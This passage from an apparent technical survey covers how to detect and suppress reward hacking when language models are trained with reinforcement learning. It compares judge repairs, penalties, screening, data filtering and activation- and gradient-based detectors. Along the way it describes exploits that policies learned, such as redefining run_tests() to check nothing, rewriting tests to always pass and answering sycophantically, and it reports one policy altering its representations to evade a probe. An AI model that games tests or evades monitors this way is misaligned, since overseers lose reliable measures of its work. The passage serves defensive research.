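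To repair this kind of flaw, Zhao and colleagues added negative examples to a judge's training data. The original data had 160,000 responses, which a larger model had labelled correct or incorrect. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which usually restates the task. They labelled all of these fragments incorrect. In classifier terms, the fragments are bias-conflicting examples, which the original data lacked or had too few of.

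They then tested judges with ten near-empty responses on questions from five benchmarks, after checking that none of the ten appeared in the added data. The table gives false-positive rates in percent. The last column gives the highest rate for any single response on any single benchmark.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
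| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the original data | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the added negatives | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The last two rows give the fair comparison for the repair, since they differ in the added examples. Ordinary training as a judge had already removed most of the problem, and the added negative examples removed most of what was left. They did not make the judge too strict. Its agreement with human judgments, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without them.

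These results come from testing the judge on fixed responses, not from repeating the collapsed run with the repaired judge. A policy in training would generate far more than ten responses, and some could be wrong in ways the added examples don't cover.

Zhao and colleagues also found a simpler, partial fix: leaving the question out of the judge's prompt so that it only compares the response with the reference answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, this lowered the average false-positive rate from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On a benchmark of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question to assess such answers. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five judgments had inconsistent effects, lowering the overall rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raising it for Qwen2.5-7B from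 12.6% to 40.4%.

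## Penalizing or dropping rollouts that use a known exploit

Sometimes nobody can repair the verifier, or a repair only partly removes the exploit. If the exploit is known, a detector can flag rollouts that appear to use it. A *penalty* lowers the reward of a flagged rollout, while *screening* leaves the rollout out of the update.

The detector serves as the bias-only model, because it identifies the rollouts that the exploit explains. The examples a bias-only model finds still have correct labels, so product of experts and reweighting only reduce their influence, much as screening does. A rollout that uses an exploit, however, has the wrong reward, which a penalty can correct. With a perfect detector, a penalty equal to the reward for passing would give every exploit the same reward as any other wrong answer.

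A detector can be a short program, a language-model judge, or a *probe* (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations). A penalty can also come directly from the policy's internal representations, as in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026).

### The effect of a penalty at the optimum

At the KL-regularized optimum, the probability of a response y is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Suppose the verifier gives a reward of 1 to both a correct answer a and an exploit e, and the detector subtracts c from the exploit's reward. Dividing the two probabilities gives

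π*(e|x) / π*(a|x) = [π_ref(e|x) / π_ref(a|x)] · exp((1 − c)/β) / exp(1/β) = [π_ref(e|x) / π_ref(a|x)] · exp(−c/β)

The penalty therefore multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to the correct answer by exp(−c/β). With c = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 0.007. Without a penalty, the factor is 1, so the odds are the same as in the reference policy.

The factor only compares exploits to correct answers, and on some prompts the policy gives no correct answers. The table uses the earlier example, where the reference policy gave the correct answer 10% of the time, an exploit 2% and rejected answers 88%, and β was 0.2. The last column is for a second prompt, where the reference policy uses the exploit 2% of the time and otherwise fails. All figures are percentages at the optimum.

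| Penalty c | Correct | Exploit | Rejected | Exploit on the unsolvable prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 16 | 5 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 94 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 2 |

A penalty of 0.5 nearly removes the exploit on the first prompt. On the second prompt, the exploit still becomes ten times as common as it was in the reference policy, because its reward after the penalty is 0.5 and everything else the policy can produce gets 0. A penalty of 1 keeps the exploit at its starting rate on the second prompt, and reducing it below that rate would require a larger penalty.

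In practice β is often far smaller than in these examples. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) sets it to 0.001. At that value even a penalty of 0.01 would multiply the odds by 0.00005, but much larger penalties sometimes failed in the paper's experiments. A few hundred training steps don't reach the optimum, so the result also depends on which rollouts each step reinforces.

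### The effect on a batch of rollouts

The table gives the GRPO advantages under different treatments of the exploits for two hypothetical prompts. The first prompt has eight rollouts, of which two are correct, three use the exploit and three are honest failures. The last two columns are for a harder prompt with three exploits, five honest failures and no correct rollouts.

| Treatment of the exploits | Correct | Exploit | Honest failure | Exploit, none correct | Honest failure, none correct |
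|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified (reward 1) | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Reward set to 0.5 | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Reward set to 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Screened out | +1.22 | none | −0.82 | none | 0 |
| Reward set to −1 | +1.44 | −1.12 | +0.16 | −1.29 | +0.77 |

Setting the exploits' reward to 0 gives the correct rollouts their largest advantage, because they are then the only ones with any reward. Screening calculates the mean and standard deviation from the other five rollouts, so it neither encourages nor discourages the exploits directly.

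If exploits get a reward of −1, the honest failures get a positive advantage even though their answers are wrong. GRPO compares each rollout only with the others for the same prompt, and the mean reward here is (2 − 3)/8 = −0.125, so the failures' reward of 0 is above average. This happens whenever the penalized exploits outnumber the correct rollouts, so it should fade as exploits become rarer. With three correct rollouts, one exploit and four honest failures, the mean is +0.25 and the failures' advantage is negative again, at −0.38.

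On the harder prompt, setting the reward to 0 and screening both give the policy nothing to learn from, because all the remaining rewards are equal. Only a negative reward discourages the exploit there, by teaching the policy to fail without cheating. An engineer may want this on a problem the policy can't yet solve, although it doesn't make the policy better at solving it.

Lowering the exploit's reward from 1 to 0.5 has no effect on the harder prompt, where no rollout is correct. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 0.5 and 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Any penalty that leaves the exploit with some reward has this weakness on such prompts.

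### Penalties and screening on programming problems

Wong, Engels and Nanda first compared penalties with screening in December 2025. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. They mentioned in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. A policy could replace the real tests by defining its own run_tests(), for instance one that checked nothing. This loophole was open on every problem, so the exploit's universality was 1. Running the policy's code before defining the tests would probably close the loophole, but the researchers left it open to study it.

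A rollout counted as an exploit if it passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones. Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in only 0.09% of its responses. Without treatment, exploits became dominant after about 80 to 100 training steps in every run. By the end of training, the policy used the exploit in 79% of its responses to test problems, and in another 14% it replaced the tests but also solved the problem. The test prompts used different names for the function, so the policy had learned a method rather than a fixed string.

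A rollout earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for correctly formatted code. The penalty was also 3 points, so a detected exploit earned the same as an honest failure. This matches the row in the table above where the exploit's reward is 0.

With a perfect detector, which used the real tests, the penalty kept exploits at about 0% and screening kept them at 0.9%. Both policies solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. It is unclear why, since removing exploits should at best match training in an environment that has none.

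The researchers then lowered the detector's accuracy to 90% and 70% by flipping some of its verdicts at random. They also tried a probe trained on examples of the exploit and a judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5, with three runs for each combination. Most runs either avoided the exploit almost entirely or ended with exploits in 40 to 60% of responses. Screening and penalties had the same number of runs, but exploits exceeded 20% of responses in four screening runs and only one penalty run.

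Penalties harmed task accuracy more than screening did. When a detector wrongly flags a good rollout, screening only discards it, while a penalty trains the policy away from a good solution. With equally accurate detectors, policies trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

During training, the judge was right only about half the time, but it still flagged roughly 85 to 95% of the exploits. Penalizing the flagged rollouts gave some protection against the exploit. When they were screened out instead, two of the three runs still learned the exploit. Both methods reduced task accuracy because so many of the judge's flags were false alarms.

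A later version of the study, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added medical conversations in which the policy earned partial reward for sycophancy. Its best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole and did not significantly increase exploits.

### Why screening leaks

Wong and colleagues found that screening can fail even with a perfect detector. In their 2026 experiments, which ran for 400 steps instead of 200, exploits took over in four of ten runs with this setup, even though no exploit had contributed to the reward signal in those runs.

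The detector did not flag correct solutions that also replaced the tests, because its definition of an exploit excluded them. These rollouts earned full reward, which reinforced replacing the tests. A policy that has learned to do this produces an exploit when its solution is wrong, and screening never gives the exploit a lower reward.

Suppose both correct rollouts in the batch of eight also replaced the tests. Under screening, the advantages of all rollouts that replaced the tests sum to 2 × 1.22 = +2.45. If the three exploits stay in the batch with a reward of 0, the sum is 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = +1.73, and with a reward of −1 it is −0.48. The penalty also keeps the contrast between correct rollouts and exploits in the training signal, while screening removes it.

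An engineer can reduce this leak by flagging every rollout that replaces the tests, whether or not its solution is correct, but this discards some good solutions. In later experiments, Wong and colleagues similarly combined screening with a more sensitive detector that would also catch many of the failed attempts.

Screening also gives more influence to the exploits that a detector misses. In one of the 2025 runs, the detector came to flag more than half of all rollouts, and missed exploits then made up most of what remained in each update. The harder prompt from the table shows how this works. If the detector misses one of the three exploits, that exploit is the only rewarded rollout:

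| Treatment of the flagged exploits | Missed exploit | Each flagged exploit | Sum over the three exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out | +2.24 | none | +2.24 |
| Reward set to 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.89 |
| Reward set to −1 | +1.88 | −1.46 | −1.04 |

Only the negative reward outweighs the missed exploit. Setting the reward to 0 is slightly better than screening, but both methods still push the policy towards the exploit, even though the detector caught two of the three rollouts that used it.

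### How large the penalty needs to be

Expected rewards give a rough answer. Let R be the reward for passing, c the penalty, d the share of exploits that the detector flags, and f the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability s, it earns sR − cf on average, while an exploit earns R − cd. Honesty pays more when

c · (d − f) > (1 − s) · R

A perfect detector has d = 1 and f = 0, so a penalty equal to R is enough on any problem that the policy sometimes solves. If the detector is 90% accurate and its errors are random, d − f is 0.8, and the same penalty works only if the policy succeeds on more than 20% of its attempts. At 70% accuracy, d − f is 0.4 and the required success rate rises to 60%.

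In the 2025 penalty run where exploits spread, the detector was 90% accurate and exploits reached about 20% of rollouts. An exploit earned 0.5 points if detected and 3.5 if missed, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an unflagged wrong answer. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the exploits' average to −0.1. It would also have taken more points from each rollout flagged by mistake.

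The inequality is only a guide, because the policy has to sample an exploit before the exploit's reward can affect training, and a few missed exploits early on can change a run. According to the inequality, the 70% detector should have failed on most of the LeetCode problems, but none of its three penalty runs ended with more than 20% exploits.

Instead of choosing c in advance, one can let it change during training. *IR³* (2026) describes a penalty whose weight rises while the estimated reward from exploits is above a set ceiling and falls when the estimate is below it. This still depends on a good estimate of how much the policy is exploiting, since missed exploits don't count towards the ceiling.

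### Random errors and consistent errors

A detector that errs at random can work better than a more accurate one that makes consistent mistakes. Wong and colleagues tested this in 2026 with ten runs for each detector and a penalty equal to the reward for passing. Two of the detectors had learned their task without examples of this exploit: a probe trained on other kinds of deception, and a judge, Qwen3 235B, given a general description of cheating. The probe was 76% accurate and the judge 86% on labelled responses collected beforehand, but most of the runs with these detectors still ended in exploitation.

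Detectors with random errors, at 70% and 90% accuracy, suppressed exploits and preserved task accuracy as well as or better than the learned detectors. Neither overall accuracy nor the balance between missed exploits and false alarms can explain this. On the labelled responses, d − f was 0.64 for the judge, 0.41 for the probe and 0.40 for the random detector at 70% accuracy.

The KL-regularized optimum suggests why the pattern of errors matters. Suppose a detector flags 90% of exploits and 10% of correct answers, with c = 0.5 and β = 0.1. If the errors are random, the expected penalty is 0.45 for every exploit and 0.05 for every correct answer. The odds of exploit to correct answer then fall by a factor of exp(−4), to about 0.02 of their original value. If the detector always misses the same 10% of exploits, those keep their full reward, and the odds fall only to about 0.12. A larger penalty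 would not help much, because it never applies to the exploits the detector misses. Gupta and Joshi's survey found the same contrast in verifiers.

Learned detectors can also lose accuracy as the policy trains against them, so a good score on a fixed test set doesn't guarantee that they will work during training.

The probe in the 2025 experiments did much better than the one in 2026. It was about 80% accurate during training, and none of the three runs that used it for the penalty learned the exploit. Those runs were half as long, which may have helped, but the 2025 probe had also been trained on examples of the exploit itself. So knowing the exploit is valuable even when the detector is a trained network.

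### Easier problems

The mix of training problems affects how readily a policy learns an exploit. Wong and colleagues compared three sets of 992 LeetCode problems, on which the untrained model's success rates were 20%, 38% and 49%. Without a detector, exploits came to dominate all ten runs on the hardest set but 60% of runs on the easiest. On the easiest set, exploits also appeared about 70 steps later, and the trained policies solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems. Runs that used a probe or judge as a penalty showed the same trends.

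To check whether easier problems had only delayed the exploit, Wong and colleagues continued the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps and saw only minor changes.

GRPO's advantages probably explain this result, since an exploit is reinforced most when it is the only accepted rollout. If four of the other seven rollouts solve the problem honestly, the exploit's advantage drops from +2.65 to +0.77, and each of the four correct rollouts gets the same advantage. Wong and colleagues changed the problems rather than their weights, but their result suggests that putting extra weight on hard prompts, as group DRO with difficulty bins does, risks encouraging exploits when the verifier is faulty.

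### Removing exploits before reinforcement learning

Many policies first learn from responses written by a stronger model, in a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. If some of those responses contain an exploit, the policy learns it before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* measured this effect with an arithmetic game in which the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target.

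The policy returns two files, one with its solution and one with the tests. It can cheat by rewriting the tests to always pass, or by changing the numbers or the target. The verifier runs only the returned tests, but a separate program can check the arithmetic against the original problem, so the true success rate is easy to calculate.

The researchers collected about 16,000 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. Filtering by test results is a common way to clean such data, but about 1.2% of the remaining responses, or fewer than 200, were exploits. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution.

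Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to exploit the verifier. After fine-tuning on the o4-mini responses, two of the others, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached exploit rates of 80 to 90% during reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

Another experiment kept the fine-tuning data at 2,000 responses and varied the share of exploits. When 5% were exploits, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at an exploit rate of about 19%. With 10% or 20%, the rate was roughly 45 to 52%. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached about 80% in every case, but took longer when the share was lower.

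The researchers then tried several remedies on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the most susceptible model. One was a penalty that lowers the reward for an exploit from 1 to 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three values brought the exploit rate below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. True accuracy recovered and kept improving with the penalties, but a strict instruction not to touch the tests reduced it to zero. Inoculation prompting, which requests the exploit only during training, held true accuracy back early on.

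Each of these penalties leaves the exploit with some reward. In the batch with two correct rollouts, three exploits and three honest failures, the exploits' advantage would be +0.52 with p = 0.25, +0.16 with p = 0.5 and −0.24 with p = 0.75. Only the largest penalty discourages the exploit in that batch, which fits the order of the results, although the smaller ones still give correct answers a higher advantage. The penalties probably worked because the policy could solve many of the problems, and they might be much less effective when correct rollouts are rare.

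Increasing the penalty also reduced cheating on other programming tasks. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

**Filtering the data once.** Removing every exploit from the fine-tuning data worked even better. Exploits stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and true accuracy reached about 78%, the highest of any condition. The verifier was just as faulty as before, but the policy rarely produced the exploit, so training rarely rewarded it. In the KL-regularized optimum, the filter lowers the starting odds π_ref(e|x) / π_ref(a|x), while a penalty lowers the factor that multiplies them, so an engineer can use both.

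The filter requires checking which responses are truly correct, but only once, before reinforcement learning starts. The penalty requires a check on every rollout, which in this experiment would have meant roughly 160,000 checks, compared with 15,599 for the filter. The penalty's checks can be much simpler, however, because every exploit in the game involves editing something that the policy should leave alone. A program can catch the edit by comparing the files with the originals, without needing the correct answer. Replacing the verifier's reward with true correctness would require checking every rollout for correctness, which is more demanding.

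*Countdown-Code* recommends filtering where a one-time check is feasible and using a penalty otherwise. But a filter can only remove exploits that are in the data. Two of the eight models discovered an exploit without fine-tuning, and Qwen3-4B learned the LeetCode exploit after almost never attempting it before training. Clean data makes an exploit less likely to appear early in training, but a detector is still useful in case one appears later.

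## Finding exploit rollouts without a detector built for them

An engineer can't build a detector for an exploit nobody has noticed. Just Train Twice and similar methods infer the groups from a first model's errors, but an exploit doesn't show up as an error because the verifier accepts it. Three methods from 2026 look for other signs. *Advantage Modification* reads the policy's internal activations, *gradient fingerprints* compare how different rollouts would change the policy's parameters, and *Adversarial Reward Auditing* trains a second policy to search for exploits. Researchers tested all three on exploits they had planted or already knew about, because they needed to count the exploits to judge the results.

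### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang assume that a language model represents the idea of taking a shortcut similarly across tasks. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about programming, in which the speaker either games a measure or does the job properly. In one pair, a metric rewards closed support tickets, and the speaker either closes them without fixing anything or solves the underlying problem.

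For 60 of the pairs, they recorded the model's activations at the end of each sentence and averaged the differences:

d = (1/60) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ comes from the shortcut sentence and hᵢ⁻ from the other sentence in the pair. A new text with activations h gets the score s = h · d, which is high when the activations point in the shortcut direction. The shortcut sentence scored higher in all 20 of the remaining pairs. On programming rollouts, a random exploit scored higher than a random non-exploit about 97% of the time. With directions for verbosity, formality and code style, the rate was 51 to 57%, where chance is 50%.

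**The discount.** During training, the method compares each rollout's score with those of the other rollouts for the same prompt:

zᵢ = (sᵢ − mean(s)) / max(std(s), 0.1)

Wu and Tang write that they take the activations at the end of the prompt. Those would be identical for every rollout of a prompt, so they presumably mean the end of the response. The reward then becomes

rᵢ′ = rᵢ · (1 − α · σ(zᵢ)) if zᵢ > 0, and rᵢ′ = rᵢ otherwise

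where σ is the logistic function and α sets the strength. A rollout with a below-average score gets no bonus, since a bonus would teach the policy to push its scores down. GRPO then calculates the advantages from the discounted rewards.

At α = 2, the value in the main experiments, the discount turns the reward of every above-average rollout negative, because σ(z) is above 0.5 for any positive z. The verifier gave 0.5 points for code that compiled and another 3 for passing the tests, so the reward for an exploit with z = 1 drops from 3.5 to −1.62. With α = 1, its reward would be 0.94, still more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests. This difference probably explains why raising α from 1 to 2 cut one model's exploit rate from 84.0% to 24.9%, while larger values changed little.

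An additive version subtracts α · max(zᵢ, 0) instead. This is how the two versions treat rollouts with z = 1 when α = 2:

| Rollout | Original reward | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 3.5 | 1.5 | −1.62 |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.23 |

The additive version takes 2 points from both, so the exploit stays 3 points ahead of a failure with the same score. The multiplicative version reduces the highest rewards most, and the rollouts with those rewards are driving the policy towards the exploit. Wu and Tang also found that raising α to 5 in the additive version reduced accuracy, because it increasingly penalized legitimate rollouts.

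**Results.** Wu and Tang created the loophole deliberately by letting the policy rewrite the function that tested its LeetCode solutions. They measured exploit rates when the policy had this access and accuracy when it did not. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Phi-4-mini, exploits | Phi-4-mini, LeetCode accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B, exploits | Llama-3.2-3B, LeetCode accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
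| Loophole, no treatment | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Removing the shortcut direction while generating rollouts | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from a general judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Advantage Modification, additive | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No loophole | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The multiplicative version did best on both measures, but a quarter of Phi-4-mini's responses were still exploits. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, came fairly close to the multiplicative version on exploits. It was asked only a general question, whether a rollout seemed to exploit the evaluator, so it needed neither activations nor a description of the loophole.

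When Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini without the loophole, the multiplicative discount lowered accuracy only from 15.2% to 15.0%. The discount removes the whole reward from a correct rollout with an above-average score, but correct rollouts still earn more on average than failures if the scores are unrelated to correctness. The relative score is also weak when every rollout for a prompt is an exploit, because those with below-average scores keep their full reward.

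The method doesn't need labelled exploits to find the direction, but Wu and Tang used knowledge of the exploit to make two other choices. They tried directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated, and kept the shortcut direction because it tracked the planted exploit most closely. They then chose α from experiments that measured exploit rates. An engineer facing an unknown exploit couldn't make either choice this way.

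A policy might also learn to evade the score. Wu and Tang found that reinforcement learning barely changed the shortcut direction, but they checked models trained without the discount, whose training did not reward evasion. When Wong and colleagues penalized rollouts flagged by a probe, the policy first exploited the probe's existing errors, then changed its internal representations to lower the probe's scores. Wong and colleagues' runs lasted 400 steps and Wu and Tang's lasted 200, so the discount could become less effective in longer training.

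### Scarce honest reward

The same programming experiments give the most direct evidence on when a policy turns to an exploit. In about the first ten steps, both models often rewrote the tests but gained little reward, because they wrote real test cases that their own solutions failed. They then went back to solving the problems, but after about 25 steps they began rewriting the tests again, this time replacing them with a printed success message. Wu and Tang saw this pattern with five random seeds for each model.

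They suspected that the models returned to the exploit because honest solutions earned too little reward. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to the exploit, but Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of them and did return to it.

Easier problems differ from harder ones in more than how often they yield a reward, so Wu and Tang kept the easier problems fixed and capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 out of 256. In both models, lower caps shortened the honest phase and led to earlier successful exploits. The loophole was equally easy to use throughout, so the change came from the supply of honest reward. Wong and colleagues' comparison of LeetCode problem sets suggests the same.

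The order of the problems also affects how soon exploits become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained policies on LeetCode problems with planted loopholes and recorded when exploits first reached half of all rollouts. This happened sooner when training moved from easy problems to hard ones than it did with many other orders. They suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when correct rollouts are too rare to compete with an exploit the policy has already found. A low average difficulty may therefore not help much if the policy rarely earns reward honestly later in training.

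Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that predicts this point from a few smaller runs. For new training setups, its predicted median was off by 11.3% on average. They used it to choose four problem orders, which delayed the exploit by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones. The simulator learns from rollouts that a detector has already labelled, so it can help delay a known exploit but not discover a new one.

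### Gradient fingerprints

A policy can exploit a loophole while writing reasoning that looks plausible. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, assume that such a rollout would still change the policy's parameters in a different direction from an honest one. Their method, GRIFT, has four steps:

1. For each rollout y to a prompt x, compute the gradient of −log π(y|x), which shows how the parameters would have to change to make the rollout more likely. To save time, GRIFT uses a small set of added parameters in the five layers where the internal representation changes most.
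2. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection and scale it to length 1. The result is the rollout's *fingerprint*.
3. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with *k-means*, which assigns each one to the nearer of two cluster centres.
4. Inspect the 16 rollouts closest to each centre. The cluster with more honest rollouts becomes the honest cluster.

If a fingerprint's squared distance is d_E from the exploit centre and d_H from the honest centre, its exploit score is

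exp(−d_E) / (exp(−d_E) + exp(−d_H))

With distances of 0.4 and 1.0, for example, the score is 0.65.

The main human input is the inspection of 32 rollouts. GPT-5.3 stood in for the human expert and received no description of the loophole. Its labels only have to be accurate enough to tell the clusters apart. At one point in the mathematics run, it labeled 75% of the inspected rollouts in one cluster as honest, compared with 39% in the other.

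Wang and colleagues tested GRIFT on three tasks. For mathematics and programming, they planted hints in the prompts, such as the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. A rollout counted as an exploit if it succeeded with a correct hint but failed with a wrong one. In the third task, AR-LSAT, a policy can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice logic question after faulty reasoning. The researchers didn't plant this loophole, but they knew about it and had GPT-5 judge the reasoning. In all three tasks, the exploits produce correct answers, and the fault is in how the policy reached them.

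The table gives F1 scores in percent. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at different points to see how early the policy can give an accepted answer. The text monitor is a language model that reads the whole response.

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, early in training | 67–77 | at most 53 | at most 43 |
| Programming | about 80 | about 60 | about 10 |
| Logic | about 80 | about 60 | about 40 |

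GRIFT benefited somewhat from the inspected examples, which the other two methods didn't use. But the gradients also seem to carry extra information. In the mathematics run, clustering the policy's activations from the same layers, with the same kind of labelling, gave F1 scores of only 61 to 66%.

**When exploits dominate.** By step 20 of the mathematics run, 92% of rollouts were exploits and GRIFT's F1 score had fallen to 16%. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it started to split the exploits between clusters. If it divided 1,000 such rollouts into two equal clusters, then even if all 80 honest rollouts landed in one cluster, they would share it with 420 exploits and make up only 16% of it. Inspecting a few examples could not fix this division.

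Just Train Twice fails in a similar way if its first model overfits and leaves the error set empty, which is why Liu and colleagues stop that model early. Both methods therefore have to use a model from the stage of training when the shortcut is established but not yet universal. Missing that stage is harder to fix for a policy than for a classifier. The classifier's bias-conflicting examples are still in the dataset, so the engineer can retrain the first model for fewer passes. But a policy generates its own data, and once it nearly always exploits the reward, few honest rollouts are left to find, so the engineer would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

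**Selecting data for fine-tuning.** Wang and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before exploits took over, sampled new responses to the training prompts, and kept the accepted ones. They used the GRIFT score to discard likely exploits rather than as a reward. They then fine-tuned the policy on the remaining responses. The table gives test accuracy in percent. For mathematics and programming, it counts only answers that stay correct whether the hint is right or wrong.

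| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | not applicable |
| Reinforcement learning with the loophole | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning on a random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuning on TRACE's selection | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |

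GRIFT's selection did best on every task, but the test sets were small, and its lead over TRACE of about nine problems in mathematics and seven in logic could be chance. The programming result is clearer, because the other two selections made the policy worse than its starting checkpoint, while GRIFT's improved it by 3.7 points. Accuracy with the hint present fell from 49.5% to 32.8%, so the policy also relied less on the hint.

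Early stopping is the weak point in practice. Wang and colleagues could measure the share of exploits at each checkpoint because they knew the loophole. An engineer who doesn't know it would have to guess when to stop, or run GRIFT regularly from the start. It is also unclear whether the exploit would return if reinforcement learning resumed with the same prompts.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

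An engineer can also look for exploits before the main training run. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two networks against each other. The *Hacker* is a policy trained to get high scores from a fixed reward model. The *Auditor* is a classifier that uses the reward model's last hidden layer to estimate the probability A that a response is genuinely good. It detects exploits but doesn't check whether a response is correct.

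The Hacker's reward for a response y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) + λ log A(x, y)

where R is the reward model's score and λ is 0.5. A KL penalty keeps its language plausible. A response costs the Hacker 1.15 points if the Auditor gives it a 10% chance of being genuine, but only 0.05 points at 90%. The Hacker therefore learns to find exploits that the Auditor misses, and the Auditor trains on those in turn. It also keeps seeing older exploits that once fooled it, so that it doesn't forget them.

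Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good, and calling them exploits would mislead the Auditor. Beigi and colleagues filter them using pairs of responses that people have already ranked. For each prompt, they give the Hacker's response the value

S = (1 − C) · G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred response, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. C is the cosine similarity, in the reward model's representation, between the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one and the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's response improves on the rejected one in much the way people wanted, and S is only 0.2. If C is 0.2, S is 1.6 and the response probably counts as an exploit.

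This filter treats the human rankings as correct, so it misses exploits that match a bias in them, such as a preference for long answers. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that such exploits may need another remedy.

**Gating the reward.** After the search, a new policy trains with the reward

R(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ

where γ is 2 or 3. With γ = 2, a response keeps 64% of its reward if A is 0.8 and 4% if A is 0.2. The formula only makes sense for positive scores, since shrinking a negative score towards zero would raise it. The Auditor no longer changes at this stage.

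The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate training run for each of the three exploits. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Training | Sycophancy, % | Response length, tokens | Programming exploits, % | Programming problems solved, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
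| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Reward gated by the Auditor | 36.4 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Retraining the reward model on the exploits the Hacker found helped a lot, so the search itself accounts for much of the benefit. Gating the reward worked even better, and the policy solved slightly more programming problems.

Adversarial Reward Auditing uses more human knowledge than the other two methods. It needs ranked pairs of responses, and Beigi and colleagues checked the Auditor's examples of good responses against a measure of true quality for each task. They also chose the Auditor's size and γ separately for different exploits. Sycophancy and excessive length are well-known faults of reward models. In the programming task, the policy could see the tests and tamper with them or hardcode the answers. The method also needs a reward model with readable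 internal representations, which a set of unit tests doesn't have.

How well an Auditor performs on exploits it wasn't trained on depends on which exploits the Hacker found. In tests with Llama-2-7B, an Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced average response length from 347 tokens to 178, close to the 162 reached by one trained on length. But it lowered the rate of programming exploits only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on programming lowered it to 19.6%. An Auditor is therefore likely to miss many exploits that don't resemble those the Hacker found.

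## Letting a removable part carry the exploit

A policy trained against a detector may learn the exploits that the detector misses. Product of experts suggests another approach: let a bias-only model account for the shortcut during training, then discard that model. Two methods for language models have a similar structure. *Inoculation prompting* trains the model with an instruction that permits or requests the exploit, then omits the instruction after training. *Gradient routing* sends the updates from flagged rollouts to a set of parameters that the engineer later deletes. The parallel with product of experts is an inference from how the methods work, not an experimental result.

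### Why asking for an exploit can keep a model from learning it

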